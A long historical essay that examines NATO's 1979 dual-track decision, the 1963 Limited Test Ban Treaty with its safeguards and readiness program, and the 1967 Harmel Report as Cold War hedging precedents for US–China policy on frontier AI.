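# NATO's 1979 Dual-Track Decision and Other Cold War Hedges as Precedents for AI Policy

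## What arming and negotiating at the same time meant in the Cold War

On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defense ministers met in Brussels and agreed to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. At the same meeting, they backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) called these "two parallel and complementary approaches", and historians call the pair the dual-track decision. It is the best-known of several occasions in the Cold War when the United States and its allies built weapons against the Soviet Union while bargaining with it. They had more than one motive, but the most important for later comparisons is that they could not tell what Soviet leaders intended.

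### The problem of Soviet intentions

NATO's 1979 decision was prompted by the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet military began deploying it in 1976. West German officials feared that it would let Moscow hold the continent hostage. In August 1979, Arva Floyd, an analyst in the US State Department's intelligence bureau, argued instead that Soviet planners saw the missile as insurance. If war broke out and their conventional air offensive fell short, they would use the SS-20 to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe. Both readings appear in the declassified papers that Burr (2009) collected in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The missile's range, accuracy and mobility were consistent with both. Even on Floyd's reading, the SS-20 endangered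 people in Western Europe, because a missile that planners want for defensive reasons can still destroy the other side's forces.

The political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career studying this problem, which scholars call the security dilemma. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so each must protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make its neighbors less safe. The neighbors arm in response, and the first state's leaders take this as proof of hostility. Jervis (2001) wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile acts can come from "the hope for gain or the fear of loss", and governments can rarely tell which by watching each other's behavior. If they could, they would recognize that they were in a security dilemma and look for a way out.

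Even when a state's motive is known, whether it looks offensive or defensive can depend on how far back one traces it. Jervis's example is Cuba, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev placed nuclear missiles in 1962. Protecting Cuba was a defensive aim. Some historians hold that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles to put pressure on the Western powers in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he probably wanted that pressure largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German government, which makes the motive look defensive again.

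New technology made matters worse because each advance, as Greiner describes in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, blurred the line between offensive and defensive weapons. Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target, could be used for retaliation or for a disarming first strike, and an opponent had to consider both.

Western observers never settled the question either. In 1987, *Competing Images of the Soviet Union* described two views that still divided American debate. In one, the Soviet Union was a totalitarian state, expansionist by nature and hard to deter. In the other, it was a fairly typical great power, moved by "fear, greed, and stupidity", that disliked large risks. The two views called for different policies, because concessions might calm a frightened Soviet leadership, but an ambitious one could accept them and ask for more. Governments could not wait for an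 answer because weapons take years to build, and NATO had to decide in 1979 on missiles it wanted in Europe in 1983.

### Hedges and their two tracks

A government hedges when it chooses a policy that will work tolerably well whether its rival turns out to be hostile or willing to deal. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) compares states that hedge with farmers, commodity traders and fund managers, who also face high stakes and an uncertain future. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (Kuik and Rozman, 2020) calls hedging "insurance-seeking behavior" and stresses that it combines opposing acts so that no single outcome leaves the actor fully exposed. Kuik writes mostly about smaller states that avoid choosing between great powers, whereas the Cold War cases concern a great power and its allies facing one rival. Those cases are closer to the usage in Pacific Forum's *Understanding “hedging” in Asia-Pacific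 security*, where a hedge mixes military balancing with engagement because the target's intentions are uncertain.

Such a policy has an arming track, which builds or keeps military or technological strength, and a negotiating track, which offers limits, talks or reassurance. As with insurance, some of the spending and effort may be wasted. The weapons were unnecessary if the rival was peaceful all along, and the talks probably were if it was hostile. Unlike insurance, though, a hedge can increase the risk it is meant to guard against, because new missiles may change a nervous rival's intentions and make it dangerous.

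In August 1978, President Jimmy Carter's officials completed a review, summarized by Burr, that compared four strategies: roughly the status quo, new missiles only, arms control only, and new missiles combined with arms control. The officials thought the status quo "completely inadequate" as an answer to West German worries. New missiles without an offer of talks risked a "serious general down-turn in East-West relations". British diplomats pointed out that autumn that NATO had little to bargain with if it pursued arms control alone, because it had no comparable land-based missiles. The review did not recommend a strategy, but the drawbacks it listed for the combination were by far the mildest.

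A government can also arm first and negotiate once it feels strong, or negotiate first and arm only if the talks fail. Denmark's representative at NATO proposed something like the second approach in November 1979. He wanted to postpone the missile decision for six months and demand an immediate freeze on Soviet deployments, but nobody supported him. The ministers who met two weeks later held that a commitment to deploy was necessary for "serious negotiations", since without it the Soviet side would have no reason to give anything up.

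Yet the two tracks were partly sequential. Lunn and Williams (2019), in *The Demise of the INF Treaty*, report that NATO's arms control committee started work later than its missile committee and took the need for new missiles as its starting point. Short descriptions of the decision also differ on how the tracks were connected. According to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO’s Dual-Track Decision* (1979), NATO would deploy the missiles from 1983 if Soviet SS-20 deployment had not stopped by then, which makes the decision sound like an ultimatum. In NATO's one-sentence summary, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), the purpose of arms control is "to obviate the need for such deployments". In the more guarded full communiqué, ministers committed themselves to deploy and promised only to examine how many missiles they needed in the light of "concrete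 results" from the talks. On that wording, an agreement might reduce the deployment without canceling it.

### A short timeline

The ministers of 1979 saw their decision as continuing existing policy. They tied it to the Harmel Report, a 1967 NATO document that joined military defense to détente, the easing of tension between East and West. In his Utah lecture *The Future of the Atlantic Alliance*, Helmut Schmidt (1984), West German chancellor from 1974 to 1982, said NATO had followed a "double-track grand strategy" from 1967 until Carter's presidency, combining deterrence with cooperation over arms control. He also said that détente, which had entered official NATO language through the Harmel Report, had become "a dirty word" to some Americans by 1984.

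The main dates are these:

- **1962:** The United States and the Soviet Union come close to nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- **1963:** The two countries and Britain sign a treaty that bans all nuclear tests except those underground.
- **1967:** NATO adopts the Harmel Report.
- **1972:** The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produce the first American–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear missiles.
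- **1979:** NATO takes the dual-track decision. Later the same month Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, and détente collapses.
- **1983:** The first new American missiles arrive in Europe. In the same autumn, NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 coincides with Soviet alarm about a Western nuclear attack, the "war scare" whose seriousness historians still dispute.
- **1987:** Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolishes the whole class of missiles at issue.
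- **2019:** The INF Treaty ends after the United States withdraws, citing a new Russian missile that NATO considered a violation.

### Deterrence, the American guarantee and decoupling

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by threatening a response that would do it more harm than the attack could do it good. The United States extended its nuclear deterrence to its allies, so that a Soviet attack on West Germany might bring an American nuclear response. Such a promise is hard to make believable because, as van Hooft (2026) explains in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, the ally's survival is at stake, and probably the aggressor's too, but the protector could survive by staying out.

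While Soviet forces had little means of striking American cities, the American promise to defend Europe carried fairly little risk. European doubts about it grew after 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that its rockets could reach North America. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records a discussion of these doubts between President John F. Kennedy and French President Charles de Gaulle. De Gaulle thought the United States would use nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory directly threatened. Kennedy replied that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, and that American troops stood in Europe so that any attack there would automatically be an attack on the United States. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle answered, and then asked whether anyone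 could be certain. Kennedy countered that the Germans would have just as much reason to doubt that France, which was building its own bomb, would use it to defend them.

Decoupling is the fear that the United States would not use its nuclear forces to defend Europe because doing so would put American cities at risk. In *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Michael Rühle (2026), a former NATO official, argues that people who ask whether an American president would trade New York for London misunderstand the promise. He concedes that the answer would always be no, but says the United States never promised such a trade, only that it would not rule out a nuclear response. This is a fair account of how the guarantee works in peacetime, when an attacker has to consider that possibility, but it is less helpful to an ally who wants to know what the United States would do if an attack came.

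American governments tried to narrow the gap by keeping large forces in Europe, giving allies a part in nuclear planning, and seeking options short of all-out nuclear war. Under the older doctrine of massive retaliation, NATO would answer a Soviet attack with a huge nuclear strike. In 1967 NATO replaced it with flexible response, which called for a range of military options, from conventional defense to nuclear strikes.

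The SS-20 seemed to leave a gap in that ladder of escalation. By the late 1970s the superpowers were roughly equal in intercontinental weapons, and the SALT negotiations did not cover the SS-20. European officials worried that Soviet leaders could threaten Europe without threatening the United States, and that NATO had no suitable weapons in Europe with which to respond. American officials replied that weapons based in the United States already covered every target. Lunn and Williams report that the Europeans found this argument self-serving. NATO then had to choose the number of new missiles carefully. Too few would convince nobody, but enough to match the Soviet force might suggest that NATO could fight a nuclear war in Europe that spared American territory, which was what the allies feared.

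The dual-track decision addressed doubts about Washington as well as Moscow. West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons of its own and needed reassurance. According to a State Department memorandum of August 1978, its government also needed arms control as a "cover" at home for accepting the missiles. Part of the case for pursuing both tracks therefore rested on alliance politics and would have held even if NATO had known exactly what Soviet leaders wanted.

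### Why the question has returned

American strategy toward China has used the language of hedging for two decades. In its 2006 National Security Strategy, the US government wrote of encouraging China to choose well "while we hedge against other possibilities", and Evan Medeiros, a specialist on relations between the two countries, has described both as hedging against each other's uncertain intentions. *Balancing Acts* (Beckley, 2025), the introduction to a roundtable on American policy, still dealt with the balance between deterrence and reassurance. The same problem now arises with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The United States and China compete to build it, and each is unsure how seriously the other takes its dangers. An official in Washington who hears a Chinese counterpart call for limits cannot easily tell whether the counterpart is worried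 about the technology or wants to slow American companies down, and officials in Beijing have the same difficulty with American calls for limits. The two governments have discussed AI, most recently in 2026, while both continue to build it. Some writers on AI strategy have therefore looked to 1979 and the other Cold War cases for guidance.

### What the records can show

Much of the evidence on these cases consists of decision papers, the memoranda, minutes and cables that officials wrote before or during a choice. They record officials' reasons well but are poor evidence of what the choice led to. In September 1979, NATO's High Level Group, the committee that planned the missiles, wrote that the deployment would give Soviet leaders "the necessary incentive" to negotiate seriously. Burr judges that this turned out to be wrong, though he also notes that the long negotiations ended in the treaty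 of 1987. The group's paper establishes what the planners expected, but not what brought the treaty about. Officials also wrote differently for different readers. One American paper of April 1979 on the aims of arms control was a "candid statement" that the officials handling it thought should not be shown to the allies without changes.

Even the Western record is incomplete because of secrecy. Thirty years after the decision, the final version of NATO's decision document was still classified. For one meeting in November 1978, Burr could work out who had said what only because the State Department had released the same cable twice with different passages blacked out.

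Memoirs, speeches and interviews fill some gaps, but they are self-serving. Jervis notes that President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger defended détente on quite different grounds after leaving office, when they presented it as a way to buy time until Americans would tolerate renewed competition. Schmidt's lecture needs the same caution. He called the years of the double-track strategy the most fruitful in the alliance's history, and he had governed West Germany for several of them. He also credited the strategy with the test ban, which came four years before NATO adopted the strategy. In their recollections, Soviet officers who spent their careers on a weapon may overstate what it could do.

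Intelligence reviews draw on secret sources, but they are still estimates of what people in Moscow were thinking, and they cover only the questions analysts were asked. The intelligence section of the 1978 review covered how the Soviet military might respond to new NATO missiles, but not how the missiles might affect American–Soviet relations as a whole.

The largest gap in the evidence is on the Soviet side. The archives of the Soviet General Staff, which planned for war, remain closed, and Greiner calls the available Soviet material "only fragmentary" compared with the American files. No one has yet documented the decisions to build and deploy the SS-20. Historians therefore have much better evidence of what Western governments guessed about the Soviet Union than of whether those guesses were right. Opening the archives might not settle the argument. Jervis points out that historians have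 had far better access to the papers of 1914 and still cannot agree whether the First World War came from a security dilemma.

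## The 1963 test ban and the pledge to stay ready to resume testing

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was the first agreement to regulate the superpowers' nuclear competition. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris left the testing country's territory. To win the Senate's consent, President Kennedy promised "safeguards", steps the United States would take on its own to limit its losses if the treaty failed or the Soviet Union broke it.

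The military leaders who drew up the safeguards had a recent failure in mind. In late 1958 the three countries stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and exploded 45 devices in about two months, one of them with a force of 50 million tons of TNT. The United States carried out a small underground test in Nevada within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because Kennedy was reluctant and partly because the American test organization had to scramble to get running again. *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, an exhibit by Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American weapons laboratories, quotes Kennedy as complaining that the Soviet side had prepared its tests while negotiating. "If they fool us twice, it is our fault," he added. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat gave an American colleague a different explanation,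 saying that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military buildup and to an American program that had already tested far more weapons.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

A test in the open air produces sound waves and radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. A test deep underground may produce only a tremor, which distant observers can mistake for a small earthquake. American and British negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. The number of visits they needed depended on how many small earthquakes the country had. As Burr and Montford explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), US Air Force analysts greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that several years passed before anyone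 found the error.

In the early 1960s, the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors. By the end of 1962 it had lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and it later asked for seven. Kennedy had privately authorized his chief arms control official to settle for five. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. He said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported his account.

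Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the remaining gap of two or three inspections would have produced a treaty, because the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work either. They also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted to "introduce spies". He had some basis for saying so, since President Dwight Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If this was true, the Soviets refused largely because they wanted to hide weakness, although in Washington it looked as if they wanted to keep room for cheating.

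On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which made inspections unnecessary. He had earlier rejected much the same offer from the United States and Britain. Negotiators in Moscow settled the text between 15 and 25 July.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on how a country could leave the treaty than on many other points. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, brought a draft that allowed withdrawal in response to nuclear explosions, which would have covered a Chinese test as well as a Soviet violation. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to mention explosions, possibly because the wording implied that Moscow should do something about China. Soviet negotiators suggested a more general clause, but American officials thought it made leaving too easy. Under the compromise, a country could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided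 that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The White House had insisted on an exit because it did not expect the Senate to accept a treaty without one.

### The Joint Chiefs and their four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had resisted a test ban for years, and their opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), sent to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on 16 July, called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and said only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it. The chiefs also doubted that the right to withdraw would be worth much. To use it, the government would need agreement among its own experts that a violation had occurred, evidence that would persuade world opinion, and proof that the violation was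 serious enough to justify resisting "friendly and neutral pressure" to overlook it.

Less than four weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963. Their technical assessment was much the same. They still believed that the Soviet Union led in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up under the treaty, whereas Soviet scientists could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. But they now applied a different standard. In July they had asked whether the treaty would preserve American military strength relative to Soviet strength, and had found reasonable doubt. In August they added that a treaty that fell short on this point could still be acceptable if it brought "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere", which they found in a deeper split between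 the Soviet Union and China and in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. In July they had also thought that cheating might bring the Soviet side "progress unmatched by the United States", but they now considered it "a relatively minor factor", provided the safeguards were adequate.

Kennedy had told his advisers on 9 July that the matter was settled and a ban was to the country's advantage. The Chiefs' August statement is therefore good evidence of the terms on which they would support a treaty the president wanted, but weaker evidence of how they thought it would affect the military balance.

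Their terms were these:

- The United States would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests. This insured against falling behind in weapons technology while both sides kept the treaty.
- It would maintain modern weapons laboratories, so that scientists did not drift away to other work and leave nobody able to design or test new weapons.
- It would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests "promptly". The Chiefs were worried that the Soviet Union might suddenly drop the treaty and begin a large test series, as it had dropped the moratorium in 1961.
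- It would get better at detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work, which insured against secret tests.

The Chiefs' most serious reservation was that the test ban would produce "euphoria in the West", in which Americans and their allies would relax and stop paying for defense. The safeguards committed the government to spending that it might otherwise have cut.

This arming track worked differently from the one NATO adopted in 1979, when ministers thought a commitment to deploy missiles would give Moscow a reason to bargain. The Chiefs had to persuade senators, and they set out their safeguards a week after the treaty was signed, too late to affect what Soviet negotiators agreed to.

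The Senate party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, went to see Kennedy, who wrote to them on 10 September with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". His letter restated the safeguards in slightly different words and added promises on matters such as Cuba and East Germany. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a report for Congress, judges that the letter was instrumental in winning over Dirksen, and with him the Senate. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds. With a margin that wide, the safeguards were probably not the only cause. The treaty was also popular, and Kennedy had campaigned hard for it. But the vote would have been very different if the Chiefs had testified against the treaty.

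Soon afterward, on 16 October, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American nuclear weapons, asked for another $17.9 million for construction. The project list in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963) assigns all but $630,000 of it to the three weapons laboratories. The list includes $255,000 for a bigger cafeteria and $5.9 million for a radiochemistry building.

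### Staying ready to test in the atmosphere

The readiness program was based at several sites in Hawaii and at Johnston Island, a Pacific atoll from which the United States had fired nuclear missiles in 1958 and 1962. The Air Force converted three jets, designated NC-135, into flying laboratories for measuring explosions. Every year from 1964 to 1968, crews rehearsed a full test series in the Pacific. B-52 bombers dropped dummy bombs packed with instruments, and the NC-135s recorded the results. The 1967 exercise involved a task force of 971 people. Between rehearsals, the crews practiced on scientific expeditions, including a 1966 flight that followed a solar eclipse off Brazil.

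In September 1964 the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Nuclear Tests* (1964) that American agencies were considering how to resume testing within two or three months of a Soviet breach of the test ban. From 1965 the American program could begin dropping test bombs from aircraft, and launch some missiles, two months after an order, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities, FY-1971* (1970).

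This readiness did not last long. By 1968, planners were more interested in high-altitude tests of warheads for missile defense, which took longer to prepare, than in tests of bombs dropped from aircraft. Budgets were also tight. In October 1969 the commission and the Defense Department agreed to cut the program and accept a slower response. They ended the joint exercises, halved contractor support and put off buying instruments until someone decided to test. The expected delay rose to five or six months for the first tests of new devices, and to 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of the Spartan defensive missile. By September 1970 workers had moved the rocket launchers at Johnston Island from their pads into storage. The program had disposed of its construction machinery and lent some of its Hawaiian buildings to the Post Office. The commission would have to find most of the equipment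 it needed before it could test again.

Further cuts came in 1974. Sandia National Laboratories dates the end of the program to 1975, after it lost Air Force support and it became clear that atmospheric testing would not resume. In January 1976, President Gerald Ford redefined the safeguard as keeping a "basic capability" to test in the atmosphere, omitting the word "promptly". Medalia explains that underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, that resuming them would probably have been unpopular, and that staying ready was expensive. Congress banned spending on the remaining capability in 1993. Burr and Montford estimate the cost over the whole period at $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

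The Chiefs, who had demanded this safeguard, did not treat its decline as a crisis. Their regular progress reports on the safeguards appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). In the report for July 1975 to September 1976, they rated support for readiness "adequate" and support for underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate". Presumably they were judging readiness by the lower standard Ford had set. Readiness had lasted at full strength for about five years, a precedent that matters for proposals to pause AI training while staying ready to resume.

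### Leaks from underground tests

The safeguard on underground testing fared much better. In 1962, the year before the treaty, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests of all kinds. By the standard counts, the United States conducted more than 700 underground tests after signing, compared with a little over 100 before, and the Soviet Union conducted nearly 500, compared with two.

Some of these tests leaked gas and radioactive particles through cracks in the ground, a process called venting, and the leaks drifted across borders. They may have breached the treaty's ban on spreading "radioactive debris", which the negotiators had never discussed how to interpret. The Soviet government held that the ban covered only particles, while American officials read it more strictly and included gases. Papers in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show how the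 two governments dealt with the problem.

In an early case, American monitors in the Far East collected debris from a Soviet test on 15 January 1965. Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and acknowledged that it might have been an accident. Dobrynin denied that any debris had left the Soviet Union. The press reported this incident and several later ones. In 1967, Dobrynin asked the Americans to stop raising such cases because opponents of the treaty could exploit them.

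American tests also leaked. In April 1966, gas from a test in Nevada formed a cloud that moved toward the Midwest, and officials temporarily took a herd of dairy cows off fresh grass. The worst American leak came from the Baneberry test on 18 December 1970, which opened a fissure more than 300 feet long and sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high. Eighty-six workers needed decontamination, and Canadian authorities detected particles on their side of the border. The Atomic Energy Commission stopped underground testing for six months and put much more effort into containment. When Dobrynin complained, an American official handed him a note about leaks from Soviet tests that same month.

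By then, both governments were keeping these exchanges quiet. In December 1971, an American diplomat told a British colleague that there had been six Soviet leaks in the past year. He said the United States protested to have a record to show Congress and to encourage better containment, but also wanted to preserve the "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". No written agreement has come to light, and he may have meant only an informal practice that suited both sides. Private protests continued into the mid-1980s, and the American government acknowledged them in May 1986, after the Chernobyl accident.

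The Chiefs had correctly predicted in July 1963 that ambiguous violations would be hard to act on. Neither government came close to withdrawing from the treaty. But the leaks gave neither side the kind of military advantage the Chiefs had feared, so overlooking them did little harm to security. It did harm the public, who learned less than they might have about radioactive material in the air. Secrecy also shielded American testing from criticism, which the diplomat of 1971 counted as one of its benefits.

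### Whether the safeguards emptied the treaty

On one view, the safeguards made a useful treaty possible. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing there until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The health gain was substantial. A 2001 U.S. government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The treaty also deepened the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, as the Chiefs had hoped.

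Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, accept that the treaty cut fallout but argue that it did nothing to slow weapons development and "merely drove it underground". They say Kennedy accepted this to win the Chiefs' support. There is good evidence that the treaty did little to restrain development. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that without the tests conducted since 1963, the latest American missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. He had an interest in praising the tests, but nobody has suggested that they achieved nothing. Burr and Montford also include the record of a conversation in which McNamara, who favored the treaty, promoted it to the West German chancellor by saying it would put American nuclear technology permanently beyond Soviet reach.

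The order of events counts against part of this criticism. Underground tests stayed legal because Khrushchev would not accept inspections, and the negotiators had settled that before the Chiefs set their conditions for supporting the treaty. The treaty would have permitted every one of the underground tests even without the safeguards. The safeguards added a commitment to test. Kennedy might otherwise have tested less, or treated the underground program as something to trade away later, but he promised the Senate that it would be large and permanent.

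That promise did more to prevent a later ban on all tests than to undermine the 1963 treaty. When President Carter tried to negotiate such a ban in 1977, the Chiefs told the administration that an "aggressive, comprehensive" underground program was essential, and cited the safeguards of 1963 as a reason. A year later they said they could not support a ban unless it allowed enough testing to maintain confidence in existing warheads. The treaty itself also made a complete ban harder to reach because, as Kimball and Boese point out, much of the public pressure for one disappeared once the mushroom clouds were gone.

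### The safeguards of the 1990s and the Senate vote of 1999

The United States has conducted no nuclear test explosion since September 1992, when Congress was about to impose a moratorium. In 1995, President Bill Clinton announced his support for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, and attached six safeguards modeled on those of 1963. Their text, given in the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*, keeps much of the original language about laboratories and monitoring. The first 1963 safeguard had called for vigorous underground testing, which the new treaty would forbid, so Clinton replaced it with "stockpile stewardship", a program to check aging warheads through laboratory experiments and computing. He also added that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if his officials could no longer certify that a crucial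 type of warhead was safe and reliable.

The Joint Chiefs again supported the treaty on condition that the safeguards came with it. In October 1999 the Senate adopted a version of them without objection. Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate then rejected the treaty, which received 48 of the 67 votes it needed, with 51 against.

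The 1963 safeguards let the weapons laboratories continue most of their work. In 1999 the safeguards were meant to substitute for testing, and opponents did not believe anything could. They also thought other countries could test in secret. Medalia notes a further objection, that the government had not lived up to its earlier safeguards and would not do better with new ones. The history of the readiness program gave that argument some force. Kennedy had made his promises in a letter, and twelve years later Ford was free to redefine one of them. Joseph Biden, then a senator, proposed to address part of the objection by writing the safeguards into the Senate's resolution of approval, which would bind later presidents.

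The safeguards attached to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty never took effect because the treaty failed, but Congress still funded much of the work they covered. In the 1996 through 2008 budgets, it gave stockpile stewardship $68.9 billion, slightly more than presidents had requested.

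## The 1967 Harmel Report and NATO's doctrine of defense and détente

The safeguards of 1963 persuaded American generals and senators to accept a treaty. Four years later, NATO needed a policy that fifteen governments could accept despite disagreeing about how dangerous the Soviet Union still was and what talking to it could achieve. The Harmel Report, which their foreign ministers approved on 14 December 1967, set out that policy. NATO kept to the report's doctrine of defense and détente for the rest of the Cold War, including in the dual-track decision of 1979.

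### Why NATO needed a new purpose

In March 1966, President de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, through which allied officers would direct the members' forces in a war. France stayed in the alliance but expelled NATO's institutions, and the council on which all members sit moved from Paris to Brussels. De Gaulle wanted Europe to move beyond the two blocs, and that summer he went to Moscow to promote détente on his own terms.

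Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty allowed any member to leave on one year's notice from 1969, when the treaty would have been in force for twenty years. Some people feared that NATO would not survive past that date. *Harmel Report*, an official NATO history, calls these fears unjustified because the article let individual members leave without ending the treaty for the others.

Public doubt was harder to deal with. Relations with Moscow had eased after the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet attack seemed unlikely, which made an alliance meant only to deter one harder to justify. A speaker at a May 1967 conference argued that neutralist feeling and national pride had grown as the need for defense came to look less acute. He took "meagre consolation" from similar moods in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with Eastern Europe, according to the record by IAI (1967), an Italian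 research institute. *Détente versus Alliance* (Bozo, 1998) describes NATO's trouble as fundamentally "a crisis of legitimacy".

### Harmel's study and its quarrels

In December 1966 Pierre Harmel, Belgium's foreign minister, proposed that the allies study how the world had changed since 1949 and what NATO should do about it. According to *In memoriam Pierre Harmel* (Coolsaet, 2009), Harmel wanted a "new bible" for the alliance and thought political approaches to European security should take priority over military ones. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, agreed on condition that the study not lead toward political integration. The CIA found his consent surprising and noted in *The Harmel Study* that he came to regret it.

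NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, chaired the study, and its four working groups began in April 1967. A British and a West German official led the group on East–West relations. Paul-Henri Spaak, a Belgian and former NATO secretary general, led the group on relations among the allies. Foy Kohler, an American diplomat, led the group on defense policy, and C.L. Patijn, a Dutch professor, led the group on the rest of the world. Some governments complained that the groups' methods were chaotic and that Spaak was too theoretical.

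Spaak's group could not agree on what NATO was for. Some allies wanted an Atlantic community whose members would coordinate their foreign policies, whereas France wanted a military tool that independent states could use. *The divide* (Rynning, 2017), a history that draws on NATO's files, quotes Spaak's conclusion that "no real progress can be made" while the disagreement lasted.

The group on East–West relations disagreed about whether détente was a means or an end. Since 1955 West Germany had refused in principle to open relations with countries that recognized East Germany. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger was relaxing this rule, and exchanged ambassadors with Romania in 1967, but he still saw détente as the condition Europe would reach once a settlement had united Germany. Most other allies, with the British among the more hopeful, thought small agreements with the East could come first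 and make a settlement possible later. To counter Soviet propaganda, they were also willing to consider a European security conference, which the Warsaw Pact had been demanding, though they knew it might encourage Soviet efforts to draw West Germany out of NATO by offering a united but neutral Germany. West German officials accepted the idea reluctantly, and only at the very end.

American officials worried that the result would be bland. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967), sent that September, asked for a short public document "designed for maximum public impact". Officials wanted at least one major proposal from each group, because statements about Western strength were necessary but "relatively undramatic". One idea they favored was a "European caucus", in which the European allies would consult among themselves before NATO meetings.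 They hoped Belgium would propose it so that Washington did not have to. Harmel argued for a caucus, but the French objected and the drafters struck it out.

Brosio had to mediate between the United States, which did not want to yield to French pressure, and Britain and others, which wanted a text that France could sign. According to NATO's guide to its archives, he circulated a draft that government representatives amended on 22 November, and ministers made the last changes in December. Rynning attributes the eventual consensus to France and West Germany having run out of good alternatives. De Gaulle had promoted détente too energetically to oppose it when NATO took it up, and West Germany could not risk détente without a solid alliance behind it.

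### The text of December 1967

The Harmel Report, formally *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), has only seventeen paragraphs and gives NATO two functions. The first is to maintain enough military strength and political solidarity to deter aggression and defend the members if deterrence fails. The second is to seek "a more stable relationship" with the East in which governments can solve the underlying political problems, above all the division of Germany. The best-known sentence follows: "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary."

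The Harmel Report argues that military strength creates a climate of stability and confidence in which the allies can negotiate, which makes collective defense "the necessary condition" for an effective policy of détente. This explains why détente needs defense but not why defense should need détente, and Rynning accordingly calls the doctrine "defence first". In the Egmont Institute's *50th Anniversary of the Harmel Report* (2017), the political scientist Alexander Mattelaer offers a reason for the latter, which is that détente made the burden of deterrence "politically bearable" over the course of the Cold War. Voters were more willing to pay for the confrontation when they saw their governments trying to end it. Ministers could hardly have included this reason in the report, because it was meant to persuade those same voters.

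The report's wording on Germany let each side keep its position. The report states that no "final and stable settlement" is possible unless the German question is solved, which suited Kiesinger. It also describes the relaxation of tensions as part of a long process, which allowed the others to begin with small steps.

The Harmel Report's commitments are loose. The allies would keep a "suitable military capability" for as long as necessary and would study balanced reductions of forces, although conditions were still too unstable to carry them out. As sovereign states, they did not have to subordinate their policies to collective decisions. The report does not specify how much strength is adequate, what Soviet behavior would justify breaking off talks, or how long to keep offering them if Moscow refused. Its one clear limit on détente, that the pursuit of it "must not be allowed to split the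 Alliance", applies to the allies' conduct toward each other.

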